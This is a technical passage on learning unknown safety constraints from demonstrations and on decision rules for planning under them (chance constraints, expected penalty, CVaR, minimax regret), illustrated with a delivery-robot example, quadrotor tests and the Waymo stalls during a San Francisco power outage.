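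Identifying the constraint completely would take far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with one optimal expert policy for each state-action pair, provided that no policy is a mixture of the others and that the constraint limits the reward each expert can earn. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions would therefore need 400 suitable tasks. They consider this too demanding and instead prove that, with enough demonstrated tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint is on average almost as safe as the experts and earns almost as much reward on new tasks from the same distribution. Because this is an average, the policy could still be unsafe on a rare task.

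### Testing better alternatives in a learned model

Evidence about unvisited states can also come from a model of the environment. Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), the method Zhang and colleagues tested in mazes, uses a learned model to generate variations on the demonstrations, then applies the core inference of Chou and colleagues to those variations.

The program takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 copies with random changes to the actions. It predicts the result of each copy and adds up the reward, including an estimate of the reward the agent could still get afterwards. It keeps the copies that score higher than the demonstrator's actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that each copy it keeps must contain a constraint violation if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the predictions and estimates are exact.

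This method avoids the drift of the noisy-optimality likelihood because it collects evidence only against behaviour that would have been better than the demonstrators'. Z is worse than Y, so a trip along Z would not count as evidence that Z is forbidden. A neural network still has to extrapolate to places like Z. The method may also miss a separate road like X, because it searches only for small variations on what the demonstrators did.

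A better copy proves only that at least one of its states is forbidden, but CF-KKT trains the network to raise the average constraint score over all 24 states, which also penalises some permitted ones. In tests on five simulated robots, at least 92 per cent of the selected copies contained a real violation, and 75 to 100 per cent of the states in them were forbidden.

The other half of the method uses a simplified form of the KKT optimality conditions to ensure that the learned constraint permits the demonstrated states. Zhang and colleagues tested the two halves separately. The table shows the percentage of transitions each learned constraint permitted in a large set of recordings, some of them unsafe.

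| Robot and rule | True constraint | Counterfactuals only | KKT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With counterfactuals alone, the network classified every state as forbidden, since nothing in its training rewarded it for permitting one. With the KKT conditions alone, it permitted too many states in four of the five tasks. The combination came closer to the true constraint on average, but it permitted too few states in every task. Robots trained with it still broke the rules on 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, so it also permitted some forbidden states. ICSDICE, the earlier method from the maze tests, had 82 to 170 violations per 1,000 steps.

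### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

A learner can also discourage unfamiliar behaviour without inferring a constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* does this with an algorithm called SafeQIL. Like many reinforcement learning methods, SafeQIL learns a value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow.

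A second network estimates how likely it is that a state came from the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL replaces the task reward with a penalty that grows as the state looks less like the demonstrated ones. It also pushes the value of any action in these states below a ceiling taken from a similar demonstrated state, so a promising but unfamiliar shortcut should not look better than demonstrated behaviour. Actions that lead back to familiar states still get higher values than those that lead further away, so the agent can learn to recover after straying.

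The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and trained three agents per task, each with a different random seed. The table compares SafeQIL with an ordinary agent that ignores safety and with the human demonstrators, whose safety cost was zero.

| Task | Cost, ordinary agent | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, ordinary agent | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
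| Reach a goal | 49 | 34 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 29 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 70 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 | 57 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 93 per cent. But in three of the four tasks it earned less than the humans and broke rules that they never broke, so it made both kinds of error. The ceiling on values may not help much. Without it, the average cost in the goal task was 29 rather than 34, although it varied more between runs. With only three runs of each version, this difference could be due to chance.

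### Which default suits which situation

When roadworks close Y, a robot with the minimal set of constraints takes Z, and one with the tightest rule leaves the parcel at the depot. Taking Z is reasonable if the worst likely outcome is a small fine, but the robot should hold the parcel if Z might run through a school playground.

The minimal set suits situations where violations do little harm or can be reversed, and where there is good reason to think that most things are allowed. For example, before their test with the volunteers, Scobee and Sastry had already recorded people walking across the empty floor, so it made sense to forbid only what could explain the change in paths. The minimal set is also more reliable when the demonstrations cover many tasks, because a prohibition is then more likely to have affected at least one of them.

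The tightest rule suits situations where a violation would be serious and the agent can safely do nothing. It is most useful when the new tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, or when the designer knows a short list of features that the rules depend on. It is a poor choice if the agent can't safely stop, or if there are so few demonstrations that the agent would hardly ever act.

Designers who can choose which demonstrations to record should include tasks where entering the uncertain states would be useful, since these reduce both kinds of error. If they can't choose, CF-KKT can help with dangers close to the demonstrated paths, as long as the learned model is accurate there. SafeQIL's violation rates make it unsuitable on its own for rules that must never be broken.

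The default can differ from place to place. A delivery robot could treat unfamiliar roads as open and unfamiliar pavements as closed, because a mistake on a pavement is much more likely to hurt someone.

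## Choosing a decision rule for uncertain constraints

A decision rule can combine how likely a prohibition is, how much harm a violation would do and what the agent would gain. A default that permits or forbids every unfamiliar place ignores all three. Suppose roadworks have closed Y and a delivery is worth 20. After travel costs, the robot nets 16 by taking X, 10 by taking Z and 0 by staying at the depot. Given three trips by the noisily optimal couriers ($\beta=0.5$, uniform prior), X is forbidden with probability 0.98 and Z with probability 0.59.

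Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a plan $\pi$, and let $\mathcal{S}(C)$ be the set of plans that obey the candidate constraint $C$.

### Limiting which plans are allowed

The simplest rule is to plan for the most likely constraint:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\mathcal{S}(\hat C),\qquad \hat C=\arg\max_C P(C\mid D).$$

Planning with only the most likely candidate is reasonable if that candidate has nearly all the probability, or if the leading candidates all lead to the same plan. In the route example, the most likely candidate forbids both X and Z, so the robot stays. But that candidate has a probability of only 58 per cent. Under a different prior, which gives each route a 10 per cent chance of being forbidden, the most likely candidate forbids only X, and the robot takes Z regardless of the risk that Z is forbidden too, as it would with a minimal constraint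 set.

A much stricter rule is to satisfy every constraint in the version space $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\mathcal{S}(C)\ \text{ for every } C\in\mathcal{F}.$$

This applies the tightest rule to whole plans. It needs no probabilities, and if the couriers are exactly optimal, the robot stays, because one of the two remaining candidates forbids both routes. Often no useful plan satisfies the rule. Chou and colleagues give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the demonstrations would have to reveal every one of many constraints before any movement was guaranteed to be safe. Even when a plan exists, it can be inefficient. In their simulated maze for a quadrotor, planning only through guaranteed-safe space required a control effort of 6.29, compared with an average of 1.28 for a policy that accepted some uncertainty and replanned as its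 sensors detected obstacles.

A chance constraint relaxes the requirement. The plan has to be safe with at least a stated probability:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\pi\in\mathcal{S}(C)\mid D\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The designer must accept a 59 per cent risk of violation before the robot may take Z, and a 98 per cent risk before it may take X. The limit $\varepsilon$ does not depend on how bad a violation would be, so a designer who cares more about playgrounds than parking rules needs a separate limit for each. A small change in $\varepsilon$ can also reverse the robot's decision. With $\varepsilon=0.58$ the robot stays where it is no matter how valuable the parcel is, while with $\varepsilon=0.60$ it takes Z for any parcel worth more than the travel cost.

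Chou and colleagues also propose two versions that need no fixed limit. One maximises the plan's probability of being safe, and the other minimises the plan's cost divided by that probability. Both select Z over X, because Z has the higher probability (0.41 against 0.02) and the lower ratio (10/0.41, or about 24, against 4/0.02, or 200). Both versions assume that the robot has to reach its goal. If it could stay at the depot at no cost, it would always do so.

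### Putting a price on violations

The expected-penalty rule subtracts a penalty $K$ for a violation, weighted by its probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi)-K\,P\big(\pi\notin\mathcal{S}(C)\mid D\big).$$

The robot's choice now depends on $K$, as the expected values show.

| Option | $K=15$ | $K=16$ | $K=18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | **1.30** | 0.32 | −1.64 |
| Take Z | 1.15 | **0.56** | −0.62 |
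| Stay | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With a penalty of 15, the robot takes X, the route that is almost certainly forbidden, because X still nets 1 after the penalty. A low penalty lets the robot break a constraint whenever the reward is large enough to offset it. The robot takes Z only if the penalty is between about 15.4 and 16.9, and stays if it is higher.

A penalty high enough for one task may be too low for another, as Liu and colleagues' example of the two paths showed. As the penalty grows without limit, the robot chooses whichever option is least likely to break a rule.

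### A test with a dinner table

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compared four decision rules for tasks described in temporal logic. Each candidate specification combines goals with restrictions, such as placing every dish but never the bowl before the plate, so a robot that does nothing fails. A run scores 1 on each specification it satisfies and −1 on each one it breaks. The robot then maximises one of the following:

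- **Most likely:** the score on the most probable specification.
- **Maximum coverage:** the sum of the scores on all the specifications, regardless of their probability.
- **Minimum regret:** the average score, weighted by probability. Despite its name, this is a form of expected penalty.
- **Chance constrained:** the same weighted sum, but only over the most probable specifications, added in order until their total probability reaches $1-\delta$.

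In one small example, three specifications had probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. A run could satisfy the first two or the third, but not all three. The agent satisfied the first two under maximum coverage, even though the third was probably right, and satisfied the third under the weighted average. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the specifications come from different experts, and the weighted average when a learner has inferred them from demonstrations.

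In their main experiment, a robot arm set a table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that order, which leaves 6,720 valid sequences. A learner had inferred 25 possible specifications from 30 demonstrations, and the true one was the fourth most likely. The researchers ran 20,000 simulated trials under each of three rules, with two settings for the chance constraint.

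| Rule | Specifications considered | Trials with a violation | Different sequences used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta=0.3$ | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta=0.1$ | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely specification lacked one of the ordering rules, so planning for it alone failed about half the time. On the physical arm, this approach failed in 8 of 20 trials, while the other decision rules produced no violations. Planning for two more specifications as well removed nearly all the failures, even though the true specification was not among the three. Presumably at least one of the two additions contained the missing ordering rule.

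Caution seems to do little harm in the experiment, because an unnecessary ordering rule only reduces the number of ways to set the table. On the delivery routes, an unnecessary prohibition can prevent the delivery altogether.

### Giving more weight to the bad cases

The expected-penalty rule is neutral about risk, so a good chance of a gain can make up for a serious possible loss. A more cautious designer can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only over the worst cases. Let $U(\pi,C)$ be the plan's reward, minus $K$ if the plan breaks $C$. The CVaR over the worst fraction $q$ of the posterior is

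$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q[U]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma-U)\big]\Big).$$

The best $\sigma$ is the value that separates the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes from the rest, and the second term measures how far outcomes fall below it on average. For a single yes-or-no prohibition, the calculation divides the probability of a violation by $q$, with the result capped at 1. If the robot averages over the worst 80 per cent of cases, the 59 per cent risk on Z counts as 74 per cent. With a penalty of 16.5, Z has an expected value of 0.27 but a CVaR of −2.2, so the robot stays.

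With $q=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes worst-case planning, which maximises the lowest value of $U$. A worst-case planner may still accept a small penalty for breaking a rule, because it guards against a low total payoff and the penalty is only one part of that total. With a penalty of 15, X still has a total payoff of at least 1 in every case, so the worst-case planner chooses it.

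Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine CVaR with the average. Their method, BROIL, is for agents that have inferred an uncertain reward $\mathcal{R}$ from demonstrations, and a penalty for breaking a rule can be part of that reward. It chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,\mathcal{R})]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q[\psi(\pi,\mathcal{R})],$$

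where $\psi$ measures performance and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only the bad cases count) to 1 (only the average counts). Brown and colleagues compare a car that sees an unknown object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the vacuum cleaner has little to fear.

Their first experiment modelled a machine that ages through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially when the machine is old. The researchers drew 2,000 possible reward functions from a prior and computed CVaR over the worst 1 per cent. With $\lambda=1$, the policy never replaced parts. With $\lambda=0$, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ lowered average return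 slightly but gave much better results in the bad cases.

The second experiment used a grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration stayed on white cells, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. The shortest way out from the top right corner crossed red cells. With 2,000 samples from the posterior, an agent that maximised average reward took the shortcut. An agent that considered only the worst 5 per cent still crossed one red cell, because in some samples white cells were penalised too, which made a long detour risky.

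When Brown and colleagues instead defined $\psi$ as the agent's return minus the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red completely. Under this definition, samples in which white cells have a large penalty matter less, because they lower the demonstrator's return too. Samples in which red is much worse than white matter most. This change would make no difference on the delivery routes, because the couriers' route Y nets 14 under every candidate.

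Brown and colleagues point out that BROIL does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against possibilities that the posterior includes. A simpler rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this rule on a grid with one tile of unknown reward. Crossing the tile had an estimated value of 8.0, against 5.2 for going around. Planning with the mean minus two standard deviations reduced the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent went around.

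Designers also have to check which uncertainty a CVaR covers. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a known quantity, such as a robot's speed, which varies because of chance. This gives no protection against an unknown rule, because under any one candidate rule Z is either certainly allowed or certainly forbidden, so there is no bad tail to average. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead applies CVaR to a posterior over how the environment works. It also warns that some researchers define CVaR over low rewards and others over high costs.

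### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the difference between what a plan earns and what the best plan would have earned if the agent had known the constraint. The minimax regret rule chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{C\in\mathcal{F}}\ \Big(\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',C)-U(\pi,C)\Big).$$

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied this rule to uncertain rewards. If the couriers are exactly optimal and the penalty is 18, the delivery routes have the following regrets.

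| Option | If only X is forbidden | If X and Z are forbidden | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Take Z | 0 | 8 | **8** |
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the robot takes Z, because no other plan would have done better by more than 8, whichever candidate is true. A worst-case planner would stay, because the lowest possible payoff is 0 for staying, −2 for X and −8 for Z. Regan and Boutilier consider worst-case planning too conservative. Minimax regret penalizes a plan in each case by how much better the best plan would have done, so missed opportunities count as well as losses.

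The minimax regret formulation also includes randomised plans. If the robot takes Z with probability 5/9 and otherwise stays, the largest expected regret falls to 4.4. However, it would be hard to explain to someone living on Z why the robot chose at random.

The main weakness of minimax regret is that it does not use probabilities. If the couriers are only noisily optimal, all four candidates from the earlier table remain possible, including the one in which only Z is forbidden, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. Under that candidate, the robot would lose 8 on Z when it could have gained 16 on X, so the largest regret for Z rises to 24, against 16 for staying and 12 for X. The robot therefore takes X, even though X is forbidden with probability 98 per cent. Minimax regret is suitable only if the designer can first exclude very unlikely candidates.

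### Who should set the level of risk

The demonstrations do not determine $\varepsilon$, $K$, $q$ or $\lambda$, so somebody has to choose them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two views of an AI agent. If it is a proxy for its user, like a personal assistant, it should copy the user's attitude to risk. If it is an off-the-shelf tool, its developers should set that attitude, or at least restrict it, to get good results.

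In lottery experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk averse, so a robot that maximises expected value would take chances that many owners would refuse. But one person's attitude to risk is hard to measure precisely, because different methods and contexts give inconsistent results. Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue that some attitudes to risk are unacceptable whoever holds them. For example, a self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit.

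The right level of caution may also depend on how many decisions one considers together. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer or regulator is responsible for many such decisions. Across 1,000 of them, always taking the gamble would save about 1,500 people, while always choosing the certain rescue would save 1,000. Thoma concludes that systems acting on behalf of designers or regulators should be risk neutral in each choice.

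This argument is weaker for uncertain constraints because the gambles are often not independent. If a thousand delivery robots take Z and Z is forbidden, all thousand trips are violations, and the losses do not average out. A manufacturer therefore has reason to be more cautious about an unknown rule that applies to every robot than about a thousand independent risks.

It also matters who would be harmed. An owner can reasonably decide to risk a parking fine, since the owner pays it. If Z might run past a school playground, the risk falls on children who had no say in the decision. Regulators and manufacturers could sensibly set a maximum risk of breaking rules that protect other people, and let owners choose any level below it.

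### When staying put does harm

In the example so far, staying at the depot is always safe and carries no penalty. Many robots have no such option. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a planner in a dense crowd classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Self-driving taxis showed on a larger scale that stopping can cause problems. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 homes and businesses and disabled many traffic lights. According to Fortune (2025), some of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of intersections, other drivers had to swerve around them, and the company suspended its service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

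Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and delayed responses. Stanford CIS adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Waiting for confirmation may be sensible for one car at one junction, but it causes serious problems when many cars do it at once. Stationary cars can also obstruct people who urgently need help. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses.

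Designers can allow for this by giving inaction its own cost and its own possible prohibitions, such as a ban on blocking a junction. Even a small cost can change the decision. With a penalty of 18, if an undelivered parcel costs the company 1, the expected-penalty rule chooses Z, which scores −0.62, over staying, which scores −1. If an undelivered parcel costs 5, the worst-case planner also stops staying and takes X, because it treats both routes as forbidden and X is more profitable.

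## Computing cautious plans and policies

With only three routes, the robot can score each one and take the best. But a drone in a cluttered room has infinitely many possible paths, and a walking robot has to pick an action many times a second. To apply a decision rule in these cases, an algorithm has to search through plans and measure the risk of each one as it goes.

### Choosing a path together with its probability of safety

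Chou and colleagues present such an algorithm for chance constraints in their 2020 work on uncertainty-aware planning. Their extraction algorithm returns the version space as a collection of boxes of parameters, and they treat all these parameters as equally probable. The probability that a path is safe is then the fraction of the version space's volume occupied by constraints the path satisfies.

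It would take too long to calculate that share for every path in a search. The planner therefore chooses the path $\xi$ together with some new boxes of parameters $\mathcal{B}_1,\dots,\mathcal{B}_N$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\xi,\,\mathcal{B}_1,\dots,\mathcal{B}_N}\ & c(\xi)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \xi \text{ satisfies the constraint } \theta \text{ for every } \theta \text{ in every } \mathcal{B}_i,\\
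& \mathcal{B}_i\subseteq\mathcal{F},\quad \mathcal{B}_i\cap\mathcal{B}_j=\emptyset \text{ for } i\ne j,\\
& \textstyle\sum_i \mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal{B}_i)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal{F}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $c(\xi)$ is the cost of the path and $\mathcal{F}$ is the version space. The boxes must not overlap, so no constraint counts twice, and together they must fill at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the version space. The path must also obey the known rules and the laws of motion. Chou and colleagues prove that any path the planner finds meets the chance constraint. The boxes may leave out some constraints that the path satisfies, so the calculated probability can be too low but never too high. The planner may therefore miss a path with lower cost.

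In the earlier example, the restricted zone starts at the south-west corner of a district 10 kilometres square and extends $a$ kilometres east and $b$ kilometres north. After one delivery, the consistent pairs $(a,b)$ cover an area of 76. A robot drives south along a street 5 kilometres from the western edge and then turns east. The further south it turns, the shorter its trip. If it turns 3 kilometres from the southern edge, it enters the zone only if $a>5$ and $b>3$. The consistent pairs that meet both conditions cover an area of 15, so the route is safe with probability 61/76, or 80 per cent.

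A planner limited to one box would choose $a\le 4$, which has an area of 40, and so would calculate only a 53 per cent chance that the route avoids the zone. Adding a second box, with $a>4$ and $b\le 3$, raises the figure to 76 per cent, and a third raises it to the full 80 per cent. The robot has to turn about 4.5 kilometres from the southern edge to be 90 per cent sure of staying out of the zone, and at 6 kilometres to be certain.

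These figures depend on the prior. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that makes larger forbidden boxes more probable, and their planner then kept further away from the doubtful areas. In the example, a prior proportional to the zone's area reduces the probability that the 3-kilometre turn is safe from 80 to 56 per cent.

Optimising several boxes at once is slow, so in practice the planner can add them one at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed. This can give a worse answer if satisfying some of the candidates makes it impossible to satisfy others. Computation also grows exponentially with the number of forbidden boxes, as Chou and colleagues acknowledged in 2021. Their Gaussian process planner avoids this growth. It builds a tree of feasible motions and computes each branch's probability of safety from the joint normal distribution.

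### Planning with sampled constraints

When curved boundaries or complicated dynamics make the joint optimisation too hard, Chou and colleagues sample a finite number of constraints from the belief, typically 100, and pass them to an existing planner. One such planner, Minimum Constraint Removal, grows a network of short path segments and searches for the path that breaks the fewest sampled constraints.

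Another approach treats the task as a "Blindfolded Traveler's Problem", in which the robot can learn whether a segment is blocked only by trying it. For each segment $e$, the planner estimates the probability $p(e)$ that it is open from the share of samples that permit it. It then finds the path with the lowest total of $c(e)-\beta\log p(e)$, where $\beta$ sets the weight on safety.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which treats the segments as independent. In the earlier example of ten streets that a single rule opens or closes together, this planner would calculate a 60 per cent chance that the route is safe, instead of 95. Minimum Constraint Removal doesn't have this problem, because each sample is a complete constraint. Neither planner guarantees that the chance constraint holds, since a path can satisfy every sampled constraint and still break one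 that the program didn't draw.

### Replanning when sensors reveal a constraint

A robot often learns about the constraints while carrying out its plan. Each observation rules out the candidates that conflict with it, and their probability is redistributed among the rest. Suppose the robot senses on its way south that the point 4 kilometres from the southern edge is outside the zone. This rules out the pairs with $a>5$ and $b>4$, which leaves an area of 66. The probability that the 3-kilometre turn is safe rises from 80 to 92 per cent, so a robot with a 10 per cent limit can now take it.

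An observation in one place can also reduce uncertainty about a distant one if the hypothesis class links the two. In a simulation by Chou and colleagues with a curved boundary, a collision on the right side of the map would also have removed the uncertainty on the left, because only some of the candidate shapes could explain it.

The robot then replans with the updated belief. This can be too slow to do on the move, so the planner can also prepare contingency plans before the robot sets off. For each state on the first plan that is still undetermined, it assumes that the robot will find the state forbidden, updates the belief and computes a new plan from there. It then does the same for each new plan, down to a fixed depth. The resulting tree is usually small, because it branches only at undetermined states and the planner discards branches that no candidate fits. The method assumes that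 the model includes every obstacle the robot will meet. In the same paper, a robot arm met an obstacle that was missing from the model and had to compute its new plan on the spot.

Replanning can also raise a robot's risk over the whole trip above the stated limit, because the limit applies to each plan separately. A robot that accepts a 10 per cent risk on each plan can break a rule, make a new plan and accept another 10 per cent.

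### The two quadrotor tests

In the first test, a simulated quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. The weight limited how hard the quadrotor could drive its motors. A single demonstration proved that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe, but it didn't determine whether values between 97.85 and 100 were safe or how far the obstacle extended in one direction. The quadrotor had 30 time steps to reach its goal, too few for any path that satisfied every candidate constraint, so the planner looked for the path most likely to be safe. Its first plan climbed over all the possible obstacles at the risk of exceeding the control limit, and its contingency plans covered the case in which the limit was too low for that path.

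Chou and colleagues compared this planner with two others. The scenario approach sampled constraints and enforced all of them, adding more until no path satisfied them all, then used the last feasible path. An optimistic planner avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe region plus a small margin, and replanned after each violation. The new planner averaged 0.54 constraint violations per run, compared with 1.30 for the scenario approach and 9.10 for the optimistic planner, and took 1.1 seconds to plan.

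The first plan satisfied 69.1 per cent of the candidates, and the coverage of the four contingency plans implies an average of about 0.53 violations per run. Over 500,000 simulated runs, the distribution of violations closely matched the planner's predictions. However, Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints from the same belief that the planner used, so the match confirms only that the planner calculates risk correctly when its belief is right. Even then, almost a third of runs included at least one violation, which would be too many if a violation meant a crash.

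In the second test, an extra condition on the planner removed that danger. A quadrotor had to cross a maze using a laser scanner that could see 2 metres. Five demonstrations had revealed that five obstacles existed but little about their size. The planner minimised the control effort divided by the probability of safety. It also required the quadrotor to be able to see each place whose safety was uncertain from an earlier point on its path, with enough room left to brake. If an obstacle proved larger than expected, the quadrotor lost some time and effort but did not hit it.

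The average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for planning only through guaranteed-safe space. An optimistic planner that explored the edge of the unknown space averaged 5.51, because it kept flying into a passage that the demonstrations had made likely, but not certain, to be a dead end. Neither the guaranteed-safe planner nor the optimistic one used this kind of evidence.

Braking in time works for walls because a scanner detects them from a distance. It would not help a delivery robot on route Z unless there were a sign at the entrance. If the robot's sensors can't detect a rule, the robot may never find out that it has broken it, so it would have no reason to replan.

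### Tightening a learned constraint to a chosen confidence

In large continuous problems, a learner usually has a neural network rather than a version space whose volume it can measure. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows how to make such a network's constraint stricter where the network is less certain. Its method, CA-ICRL, assigns each trajectory $\tau$ a feasibility $\phi(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. The paper interprets this as the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory safe, for instance when a car changes lanes. Because the fraction is uncertain, the network outputs a Beta distribution over it.

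Earlier methods used the mean of this distribution. CA-ICRL takes a confidence level $\lambda$ from the user and replaces the mean with a lower value $\phi^*(\tau)$, which the true feasibility reaches or exceeds with probability $\lambda$:

$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)\ \ge\ \lambda.$$

$\phi^*$ is the $1-\lambda$ quantile of the distribution. CA-ICRL uses it both when fitting the constraint to the demonstrations and when training the policy.

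For example, a Beta(9, 1) distribution has a mean of 0.90, but its 10th percentile is only 0.77. At 90 per cent confidence, the policy has to treat the trajectory as if its feasibility were 0.77. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the distribution becomes Beta(90, 10), which has the same mean but a 10th percentile of about 0.86. The constraint therefore loosens as evidence accumulates, whereas a constraint based on the mean would stay the same. Low confidence levels make the constraint more permissive than the mean would. At 30 per cent, the Beta(9, 1) distribution gives 0.96.

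The network measures the amount of evidence by comparing $\tau$ with every demonstration in turn. Each comparison adds a fraction of a vote for or against feasibility, and these votes determine the two parameters of the Beta distribution. The comparisons make the method slower than its predecessors, and according to the paper, it scales poorly to very large sets of demonstrations.

### Testing whether there are enough demonstrations

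The same property lets the user test whether there are too few demonstrations. The user chooses a confidence level and a minimum reward. If the policy trained under the resulting constraint earns less than the minimum, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again. In a simulated walking task at 80 per cent confidence, the researchers raised the minimum from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200, and the number of demonstrations needed also rose. Increasing the demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward, but using up to 20,000 added little more.

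The reward can be low even when there are enough data, because the true rule may be so strict that no lawful policy reaches the minimum. Following the test would then mean collecting demonstrations forever. More demonstrations also help only if they are informative. If the couriers are optimal, another hundred trips along Y provide no information about Z. But each trip adds another comparison, so the network could still become more confident about Z, unless it has learned to give almost no weight to comparisons between very different trajectories.

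The researchers tested CA-ICRL at 70 per cent confidence on the five simulated robots and two motorway tasks that Liu and colleagues used for the variational method. They added random noise to the robots' movements and repeated each experiment 50 times. On the robots, the violation rate fell below 30 per cent in every task except the pendulum. CA-ICRL also earned more reward than four earlier methods in most comparisons. In the walking task with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward.

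The paper expects 70 per cent confidence to produce a violation rate below 30 per cent, but these are different quantities. The confidence concerns whether the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. If it is too lenient in 30 per cent of training runs, the policies from those runs may break the rule on nearly every trip, while the others never do. The average violation rate would then be about 30 per cent, but someone who deploys a single robot could get one that breaks the rule on nearly every trip. The paper lists the lack of any guarantee against violations as a limitation.

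### Whether the network's confidence is calibrated

A confidence of 90 per cent is useful only if about 90 per cent of the network's predictions at that confidence are right. To check this, the researchers simulated 500 trajectories for each robot, half of which broke the true rule. They sorted the trajectories into five groups by the network's predicted probability and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. CA-ICRL had a smaller gap than the variational method on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum.

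This makes CA-ICRL better calibrated than the alternative, but it does not establish that its 90 per cent confidence level is accurate. The check used a balanced set of trajectories, while training steers a policy towards those with high reward. In Thind and colleagues' engineering problems, a safety margin could be much less reliable at the points an optimiser chose than at random ones. The check also required the true rule, which a designer who is inferring the rule doesn't have.

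Conformal prediction provides a confidence level that does not depend on the network's own estimate. It sets aside labelled examples, measures the model's errors on them, and widens later predictions accordingly. As *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) explains, this gives the stated coverage for any model, provided the new case is exchangeable with the set-aside ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

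A point an optimiser picks is generally not exchangeable with random ones. One remedy is to make the guarantee about whole planning problems. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does this for a robot with uncertain movements but known obstacles. The robot completes its task safely with a chosen probability, averaged over planning problems from the same distribution. To apply this to unknown constraints, the designer would still need example plans labelled by whether they broke a rule, and the couriers' records contain no violations.

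### Limiting the worst runs

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, deal with a different danger. A robot that knows exactly where the forbidden area is can still slip into it by accident. Their algorithm, UAICRL, limits the cost of the worst runs instead of the average cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_q\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

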